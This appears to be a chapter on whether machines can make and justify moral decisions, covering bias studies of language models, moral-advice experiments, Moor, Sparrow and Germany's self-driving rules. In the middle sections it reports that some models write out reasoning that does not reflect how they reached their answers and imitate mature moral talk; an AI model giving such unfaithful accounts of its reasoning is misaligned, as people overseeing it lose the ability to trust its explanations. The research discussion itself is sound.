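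Language models can be biased even when a dilemma explicitly mentions protected characteristics. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials of such dilemmas with nine popular models and found significant biases in all nine.

An option that harms the person in the story is not always wrong, because that person may have done something terrible. The raters judged only who would benefit, so their answers are not a moral standard. The important result is that the model's choices change when it has to infer a detail such as race instead of reading it. If a woman's race is irrelevant to a decision, it is irrelevant however the model learns it. A model that treats her worse in one case than in the other is inconsistent, and in at least one of the cases it is responding to something that is not a reason.

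### Impressive reasons

Unlike a planner, a language model can explain its choice in ordinary language. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 explanations from 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Scout (all 2025) and the older GPT-4o. The models responded to six well-known dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that could save his wife's life. Other language models then sorted the explanations into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development.

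| Kohlberg's stages | Typical reasons | Models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Avoiding punishment, self-interest | 1% | 15% |
| 3–4 | Other people's expectations, rules and laws | 13% | 65% |
| 5–6 | Abstract principles and universal ethics | 86% | 20% |

Kohlberg considered the later stages better, so on his view the models should count as wiser than most adults. But Kasat and colleagues think the models have learned to sound like mature moral thinkers because developers train them on judgements of which answers seem ethical. They call this "moral ventriloquism". The human figures come from people who were presumably not trying to sound like philosophers, so the two columns may not measure the same thing.

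The models also got nearly the same scores on every dilemma, with averages from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. People tend to reason at different stages about different subjects. The researchers consider the models' uniformity a fault because they think a system that gives identical outputs for different problems is not reasoning about them.

I don't think the scores support such a strong conclusion. They measure what kind of reason a model gave, and two explanations can both appeal to universal principles but reach different conclusions from different facts. A committed Kantian would also score about the same on all six dilemmas, and we would normally call that principled. In addition, the scale stops at 6, so models that score above 5 have little room to vary. Uniform scores would be a fault if the models' reasons left out important differences between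 the cases, but we can't tell from a stage score whether they did.

Kasat and colleagues also report that some models, especially GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 80B (all 2025), gave high-stage reasons for choices that fit lower stages better. But Kohlberg designed his stages to classify reasons. Someone at almost any stage can decide that Heinz should steal the drug or that he should not, so it is hard to tell which stage a choice belongs to.

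*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on trolley problems and found that their explanations conflicted with their answers about 8% of the time under neutral instructions. The models that best matched human opinion, Grok 3 and Qwen-Plus, agreed with the majority in only 59% of cases. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen-Plus raised its rate of choosing to act from 59% to 66% but did not bring its answers closer to people's. This is not necessarily a failure, since the majority could be wrong.

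Even when a model's explanation fits its answer, it may not describe what caused the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), cited by Kasat and colleagues, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 routinely wrote out reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. People also invent reasons afterwards, but that does not justify relying on a machine's explanation. Substantive rationality requires responding to reasons, and to find out whether a model does, we have to change the reasons and see whether its answer changes.

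### Familiar cases with a changed detail

One way to test how a language model decides is to change an important detail in a well-known case. In a standard case from medical ethics, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life, and doctors must decide whether they may override them. The test could change the case so that the parents have already agreed to the transfusion. A model that still recommended overriding them would be answering the usual case instead of the one it was given.

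The same test would work with an old riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on an injured boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. People who assume that surgeons are men often fail to see that the surgeon is his mother. If testers added a statement that the surgeon is the boy's father, a model that still answered "his mother" would fail the test.

Overriding parents who have consented would be a mistake on any moral theory, as misreading South's odds would be, so nobody would need human answers to recognize it. It would also be a failure of instrumental rationality, because a plan for overcoming a refusal is useless if nobody has refused.

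People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. So an error of this kind would not prove that a model understands nothing. Results on famous dilemmas are still hard to interpret, because a good answer to the trolley problem may come from the many discussions of it in the training text. The rescue coordinator needs a model that notices the fishing boat in the harbour even if most stories like hers do not have one.

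### Models from different developers

If models were converging on the correct moral view, their judgments should not depend much on which company made them. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared 21 models from six developers, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. The models rated how wrong 116 actions were on a scale from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of Americans in a 2015 study. The actions included laughing at a disabled person, cheating in an exam and mocking one's own company in front of competitors.

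The models ranked kinds of action from bad to worse in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they rated cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on freedom more severely than people did, and disloyalty, disobedience and violations of sanctity less severely. Models from the same developer tended to give similar ratings. OpenAI's rated disloyalty particularly leniently, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human average.

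The models rated single actions rather than choosing between conflicting duties, so their ratings do not show which group a model would rescue. Still, someone who asks two chatbots for advice might get different answers partly because their developers trained them differently. Kirgis could not tell which part of the training was responsible. He suggests that models may be lenient about disloyalty because disloyal acts often involve honesty, which developers encourage.

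For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Someone who thinks that people care too much about loyalty and authority could read this as moral progress, but it could also be a bias that grows stronger with more training. The direction of the difference was similar across companies, but this is not independent evidence that the models are right, because companies train them on similar text and with similar methods. Distance from the average American in 2015 is not evidence that the models are wrong, either.

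## Computing a plan and justifying its values

If two chatbots give the coordinator different advice about the boat, she will want to know which advice is justified. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that nobody should leave such important decisions to a computer. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it.

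### Deciding and choosing

SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises the view Weizenbaum set out in a 1976 book. He distinguished deciding, a kind of computation that can be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgement and so can include non-mathematical factors such as emotions. He accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible, but he thought computers would always lack compassion and wisdom.

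In these terms, a planner that calculates South will save 0.2 more lives in expectation has decided something, while a coordinator who settles how much her promise matters has chosen. The distinction fits planners well, because someone has to set the promise's weight before the calculation starts. It is less helpful for language models, because nobody gives a chatbot such a weight, and it can write about compassion at length. People disagree about whether a chatbot exercises judgement, and the distinction alone cannot settle that.

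Weizenbaum also made the stronger claim that a computer might reach "correct" decisions in a court or a psychiatric clinic, but would reach them on a basis that no human being should accept. The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from outside a community may treat its members better than anyone in it, and a computer that cannot catch an infection may still be very good at choosing antibiotics. Moor held that how well a computer decides is an empirical question, and he thought the evidence in 1979 left it open for most kinds of decision.

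Moor's reply rebuts the claim that computers must be incompetent, but Weizenbaum's supporters could say that their objection doesn't depend on competence. A defendant might want a judge who understands what prison would be like, even if a program's sentences were equally accurate. Testing the program's accuracy could not refute that wish, because the wish concerns how people ought to treat one another. But the wish would not show that the program's sentence was wrong.

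### Should computers set our basic values?

Moor distinguished decisions with clear standards from those with fuzzy ones. Someone who bets on horses builds up a record of wins and losses, so it hardly matters whether they can explain their bets. A professor who grades essays has no such record, so we have to look at the reasons for each grade. Moor thought a computer could pass this kind of test too. His example was MYCIN, a medical program with more than 200 rules for identifying bacterial infections and recommending drugs. It could explain why it needed a piece of information or how it reached a conclusion. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

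He then rejected three simple limits on computers. We should not reserve for people every decision they want to make, because a computer might save many more lives in medicine. We should not reserve all the decisions they make better, because some work is so dangerous or dull that sparing people from it is worth slightly worse decisions. Nor should people always be able to override the computer. If computers drove safely and accidents soared whenever people took over, there would be a good moral argument for not letting people do so.

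Moor accepted only one limit, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are or which take priority. We judge everything else by these values, so we have no further values by which to judge them. And since we want computers to serve our goals, we should not let them replace those goals, for example by promoting the welfare of computers at the expense of people.

Moor thought that keeping computers from choosing values would hardly restrict them, because people rarely change their basic values. That may be true, but decisions constantly require priorities among those values, such as how many lives a promise is worth or how far to send a liver to reach a sicker patient. If a system infers such weights from thousands of past decisions, it is hard to say whether people or the machine set the priorities. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never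 Make?'*, argues that we cannot keep computers out of choosing values in the way Moor wanted, because values are intertwined with how computers make decisions. Designers could still follow a weaker version of Moor's rule by identifying the most important weights and asking the people affected to approve them, though they would probably miss some.

Moor's argument also assumes that our ends are decent. A society of slaveholders could use it to forbid machines to interfere with slavery. Such machines would serve the slaveholders' ends better, but those ends are terrible. Moor's limit does allow a machine to criticise people's values, as long as it leaves the decision to them. If the slaveholders listened, a machine that criticised their values might be more useful to their society than an obedient one.

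### Where the reasons run out

Suppose the planner assigns the promise a value of 0.5 lives and recommends North. If someone asks why, the coordinator can point to the scores of 2.3 and 2.0. If they ask why the promise is worth 0.5 lives, she might say that people in danger need to trust the rescue service, because those who do wait where a boat can find them, and more of them survive. The questioner could then ask why survival matters, or why it matters equally for everyone.

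Philosophers call this a regress. An objective justifies the plan, a further value justifies the objective, and that value seems to need a justification too. The ancient sceptics pointed out that such a chain must go on forever, return to an earlier answer, or stop without a further reason. The planner's arithmetic can guarantee only the first step, from the objective to the plan. There are four main proposals for dealing with the rest.

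One option is to accept some ends as given. Hume and Simon thought that reason could not select our final ends, and Moor also took basic values as given. A machine can still help people understand the ends they have. It could show the coordinator how many people die in a typical year because she keeps her promises, or reveal that something she considered an end is a means. For instance, if she would happily break any promise when doing so didn't damage trust, she probably values trust and not promises as such. But the machine could not give her a reason to offer people who do not share her ends.

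One way to justify values is to seek coherence among our moral beliefs. The philosopher John Rawls described such a method, reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We start with particular judgements we are confident about, such as that slavery is wrong, and look for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise whichever seems less credible, and continue until they fit together. In the more demanding version, we also consider rival theories and the arguments for them. The beliefs support each other, somewhat like the answers in a crossword, rather than resting on a single foundational belief.

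*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early medical program that did part of this work by learning from a medical ethicist. For each possible response to a case, such as a patient refusing treatment, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties applied: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. She also said which response was right overall. The program then searched for a rule that explained all her verdicts and used it to predict what she would advise in new cases. This is only half of Rawls's method, because MedEthEx changed its principles to fit her judgements but never flagged a judgement as mistaken. It also could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

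A more ambitious program could look for conflicts and ask her to reconsider. Indurkhya (2019), in *Is morality the last frontier for machines?*, doubts that programs trained on past data could go very far with this. He argues that they cannot make the leap people made in recognising that slavery is immoral, or the one Australia's High Court made in 1992 in rejecting the legal doctrine that the country had belonged to nobody before the settlers came. This seems too strong, because past societies also left records of principles that conflicted with slavery, and of people who pointed out the conflict. A program that searched for inconsistencies might notice it too, but would still need some ground for giving up slavery rather than the principles. A consistent slaveholder could reach an equilibrium by denying that the principles apply to everyone, and checking for coherence alone would not show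 that he is wrong.

People who cannot agree on the right answer may still accept a decision reached through a **fair public procedure**, because everyone affected had a fair say in it. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* treats this political legitimacy as a separate problem from showing that the values are correct. Machines can count votes, with all the problems that voting involves, but they can also help people deliberate. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported on a Google DeepMind system that read people's opinions on British political questions and drafted statements their group might endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

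However, nobody gains the right to impose a draft just because it is popular. Somebody has to decide who takes part and what happens to those who still object, and officials have to answer for the result. A fair procedure can also produce a bad rule. If we say people should follow that rule anyway because fairness matters, we are relying on another value, and someone can ask us to justify that too.

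**Moral knowledge.** W. D. Ross thought a mature person could simply see that making a promise creates some duty to keep it, just as they can see that a basic mathematical axiom is true. If he was right, the chain of reasons can end in something people know. A machine might learn from people who see such truths clearly and then apply them more consistently than they do. But this requires moral experts, and *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial ones tend to assume moral expertise exists without examining how anyone could have moral knowledge.

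Such a machine would be difficult to test. We trust a weather forecaster because we can check whether it rained, but we have no comparable way to check how much a promise is worth. If a machine gave 0.3 lives as the obviously correct figure, the coordinator could not verify it. She would have the same problem with a person who said this, and Ross claimed no such certainty about how to weigh one duty against another.

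A public rescue service would probably do best to combine coherence with a fair procedure, so that it can give reasons and people can dispute them. This would not end the regress for someone who rejects both the reasons and the procedure. Human decisions have the same limitation, so it does not show that machines justify their values worse than people do.

### Causes, stated reasons and justifications

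Someone who asks why the boat went South may want to know what caused the decision, what reason the coordinator gave, or what reason justifies it, and these can all differ. She may have chosen South because her brother was there, but told the inquiry that she chose it because it offered 0.2 more expected lives. That gain may or may not have been enough to justify breaking her promise. Whether South was the right choice doesn't depend on whether she was honest about her reason.

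In a program like MYCIN, the rules that produce the recommendation also produce the explanation. This makes mistakes easier to find, but a program can openly follow a rule that has no good justification. Indurkhya discusses tables that predict reoffending from the records of past offenders. The legal scholar Sonja Starr argued in 2014 that basing sentences on them amounts to discrimination, because they use people's demographic and economic background. She also pointed out that a judge choosing between one year in prison and two needs to know how the extra year would change the risk. A "high risk" rating does not give this information, so a sentence based on it could be unjustified even if its cause is clear.

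Tests have found that the reasoning language models write down often does not reflect how they reached their answers. This weakens Moor's suggestion that, when standards are fuzzy, we can judge a computer's competence by examining its justifications. A good justification is still useful, because the coordinator can assess it and act on it regardless of how the model produced it. But it is poor evidence that the model will choose well next time, when she may not be there to check.

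Indurkhya recommends that machines explain their moral decisions in ways people find psychologically compelling. He notes that people readily accept it when nurses follow triage rules, which determine who gets medical treatment first, but are reluctant to accept a machine that follows a rule in much the same way. Compelling explanations might well reduce this reluctance, but they would also make a bad decision easier to accept unless someone separately checked that the explanation was true and the reason was good.

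### Sparrow's argument from moral authority

Even an excellent argument from a machine may lack something we expect from moral advice. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man, Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treating him, he will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything possible, he will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam cannot decide, so he asks an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

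Most readers will probably feel that something has gone wrong. Sparrow contrasts Adam with a man who uses an app to calculate mortgage payments and another who follows a mechanic's advice about his car. Those two seem sensible, and if the advice turns out to be wrong, they can say they relied on the best information available, but Adam cannot excuse himself this way. Any remorse he later feels will be about his own decision, not the app's.

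Sparrow takes this idea from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who holds that ethics is personal in a way that science is not. Anyone competent can do a calculation for you, but nobody else can take over your moral dilemma. A mathematical proof is equally good whoever states it, but the weight of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has faced a similar loss and banal when printed on a tea towel. Machines have no such lives, and they lack the faces and bodies by which we tell sincere remorse from pretence. Sparrow concludes that a machine can offer moral advice only in the way a book can, and that it cannot act ethically, because it cannot face a decision as its own. Its designers and users are responsible for whatever it does.

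Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story by giving Adam an AI companion, Hal, that has observed him for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam has thought hard about his father and is stuck, time is running out, and nobody knows him better than Hal. Hal offers to advise him, and after some thought Adam agrees, accepting that he will have to live with the decision. This Adam seems much less foolish. So part of the first Adam's mistake may have been that he did not think, which would have been just as bad if he had blindly obeyed a priest.

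Gogoshin also defends the tea towel as a source of moral advice. Someone might read an important moral message on one without knowing who wrote it, and decide after some thought to apply it to their own life. Sparrow partly agrees, since he accepts that anyone can usefully explain a theoretical idea such as expected utility. When people can assess an argument for themselves, they don't need to know its author's history. If a chatbot points out that the coordinator has not considered the fishing boat in the harbour, that is useful whether or not the chatbot has ever experienced loss.

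But people cannot always assess advice fully. A woman who has refused further treatment for a dying parent may understand things about the choice that she cannot put into an argument, and her experience gives Adam some reason to trust her. Sparrow's case is stronger here, because a machine has no such experience. A record of correct answers could give Adam a reason to trust it anyway, but moral dilemmas do not provide such a record.

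Another reply is that human explanations are not reliable either. In a 2012 study, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of some of them on the form. When asked to explain their ratings, 69% of people accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many argued for the opposite of what they had originally said. A person's life history therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasons they give are their real ones. Gogoshin adds that people's values also come partly from outside themselves, so being given values by someone else cannot count decisively against machines.

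These replies weaken Sparrow's claim about advice more than his claim about responsibility. Adam is still responsible after consulting Hal, and Gogoshin agrees. A person who rationalises can later realise she has done so, feel ashamed and make amends, and others can hold her to account if she does not. If a planner sends the boat to the wrong place, the planner's designers and operators have to recognise the mistake, feel the shame and make amends, or be held to account.

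### Do people accept moral decisions from machines?

In 2018, people did not like the idea. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked Americans and Canadians how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make certain decisions. About 240 people took part in each of these two studies, and the scale ran from 1 to 5:

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
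| Life-and-death decisions while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |

Both differences are very large (*d* = 1.60 and 1.61). In the parole study, participants also rated the computer much lower than the human committee on capacity for feelings such as fear and compassion (1.20 versus 3.70), and somewhat lower on capacity to think and plan (2.73 versus 3.88). The description of parole mentioned victims' emotional testimony, which may have drawn attention to the computer's lack of feeling.

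In later studies, the aversion persisted even when participants knew the outcome was good, so it did not depend on expecting bad results. Dinerstein reports in *Moral Judgments Are Better Left To Humans Not Machines* that people were more willing to involve a machine that only advised a doctor, but at least a third still wanted the doctor to decide alone. People preferred an expert machine to an inexpert human.

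People judge what chatbots write much more favourably. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing which came from GPT-4, and they rated the model's higher than people's on most measures. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that in *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But some of the columns may have been in the model's training data, which could have given it an advantage.

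Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* by using 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release. In a pilot study at the Wharton School in 2023, people who did not know the sources rated the two kinds of advice about equally useful. When they had to pick one, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Members of the public chose it 59.6% of the time, MBA students 51.3%, and an expert panel of academics and clergy 55.5%. The panel had only 17 members, so its result is compatible with a clear preference for either source.

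The main study had 642 participants in three groups:

| What participants saw | Share of choices favouring AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma, but no advice | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

Seeing good advice may have helped people overcome their aversion, but some of the jump from 27.4% to 46.8% may come from a change in the question, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. They asked the first group whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI, and the other groups which piece of advice was more useful. The last two groups answered the same question about the same advice, so the gap of about seven percentage points between them is better evidence that people rate advice lower when they know it comes from a machine.

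### Why persuasive advice may not be justified

Meincke and colleagues conclude that AI can give ethical advice of expert quality. But they measured quality by how useful people found the advice, and people can find wrong advice useful. They might even find advice that flatters them more useful than advice that tells them to apologise. The expert panel's opinion counts for more than the public's, since experts may notice weak arguments, but the panel also judged usefulness, which doesn't prove that the advice is right.

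The writing may also have affected the result. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's columns to imitate so that differences in style would not decide the outcome, but they could not separate the substance of the advice from how smoothly it read. According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026), Appiah attributed the result to the model's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". Such an average would include any prejudices that most people in the culture share.

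There is also direct evidence that people can follow moral advice without being persuaded by its reasons. In *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, participants accepted a chatbot's advice no more readily with an argument than without one. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser, so the result is not specific to chatbots. The number of people who follow a piece of advice is therefore weak evidence of how good the reasons for it are.

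Trust is no better as a guide. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes related research in which people expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian and trusted them less for it. Someone who distrusts a machine because it counts lives has a moral objection to how it decides, which a friendlier manner would not resolve.

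### Testing for moral competence

Researchers need a test other than popularity to find out whether a model responds to good reasons. In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one approach in *Nature* that distinguishes moral performance (giving morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate). A model that has memorised good answers could perform well without being competent.

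They describe three difficulties. A model may imitate moral reasoning from its training data, which they call the facsimile problem. Many considerations can matter in one case, and a small change in any of them can change the right answer. Moral standards also differ between societies and professions, so a model used around the world may need to recognise several acceptable answers.

Haas and colleagues therefore recommend unfamiliar cases designed to expose imitation. In one, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The arrangement raises questions about family relationships, but it is not incest, despite a superficial resemblance. A model that objected on grounds of incest would be responding to that resemblance. For the rescue case, testers could change the colour of the boat, which should make no difference to the answer, and then remove the promise, which should make some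 difference. They could also check whether the model's answer changes when a user merely repeats a demand.

Such tests would be much better evidence than asking people which advice they like. They would also give a machine something closer to the record that Moor thought it could not build where standards are fuzzy, at least for cases where almost everyone agrees on what is relevant. But testers have to decide which considerations count. Someone who thinks that only results matter would want the model to ignore the promise when breaking it has no further effects, and would mark its answers differently than a follower of Ross would. The tests can show whether a model responds consistently to a set of reasons, but people would still have to justify choosing those reasons.

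### Germany's rules for self-driving cars

Governments cannot wait for philosophers to end the regress before they allow automated cars on the road. In June 2017, a German government commission on automated driving published 20 ethical rules. Under these rules, a car in an unavoidable accident should damage property or harm animals if this prevents injury to people. But the commission thought that the decision in a real dilemma, such as one life against another, depends too much on the particular situation to be standardised in advance or programmed in a way that is beyond ethical dispute.

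The commission banned choosing victims by personal features such as age, but this ban does not settle whether the number of victims may count. The commission also prohibited offsetting one victim against another, yet it said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These positions seem to conflict, because a car that swerves towards one person to spare five has apparently offset that person against the five.

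The commission's explanation depends on making the choice before an accident, when nobody knows who will be in which group. Suppose six people are each equally likely to be the one person on the left, with the other five on the right. If the car always spares the larger group, each has a one in six chance of dying, compared with five in six if it spares the smaller. All six therefore have a reason to accept the program in advance, including the person it will kill. The argument is weaker once we know who is standing where, or if the risks are unequal from the start. A cyclist who never travels by car might gain little from a program that protects full cars. The commission added that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

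The issue is especially sensitive under Germany's constitution. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground. The court held that killing the innocent passengers would treat them as mere objects. Although a car company is a private actor, a state that approves its software might face a similar objection.

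In 2021, parliament turned part of the commission's position into law by amending the Road Traffic Act. An autonomous car must have a system that avoids and reduces harm. If every option would cause harm, the system must consider the importance of what could be harmed and give human life the highest priority. If every option would endanger human lives, it must not weight those lives by personal characteristics. The law also requires a human technical supervisor who can switch off the driving function remotely, though no supervisor could resolve a dilemma in the last half second before a crash. An ordinance in 2022 added detailed technical and approval requirements.

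The statute does not say whether a car may count the people in each group. The number of people is not obviously a personal characteristic, so the wording does not seem to rule out the general programming that the commission thought might be justifiable. The constitutional objection to offsetting lives remains, however. A company using a planner like Geisslinger's would have to leave age and sex out of its formula, as his team did. The Act gives no figure for how much equality should count against overall risk.
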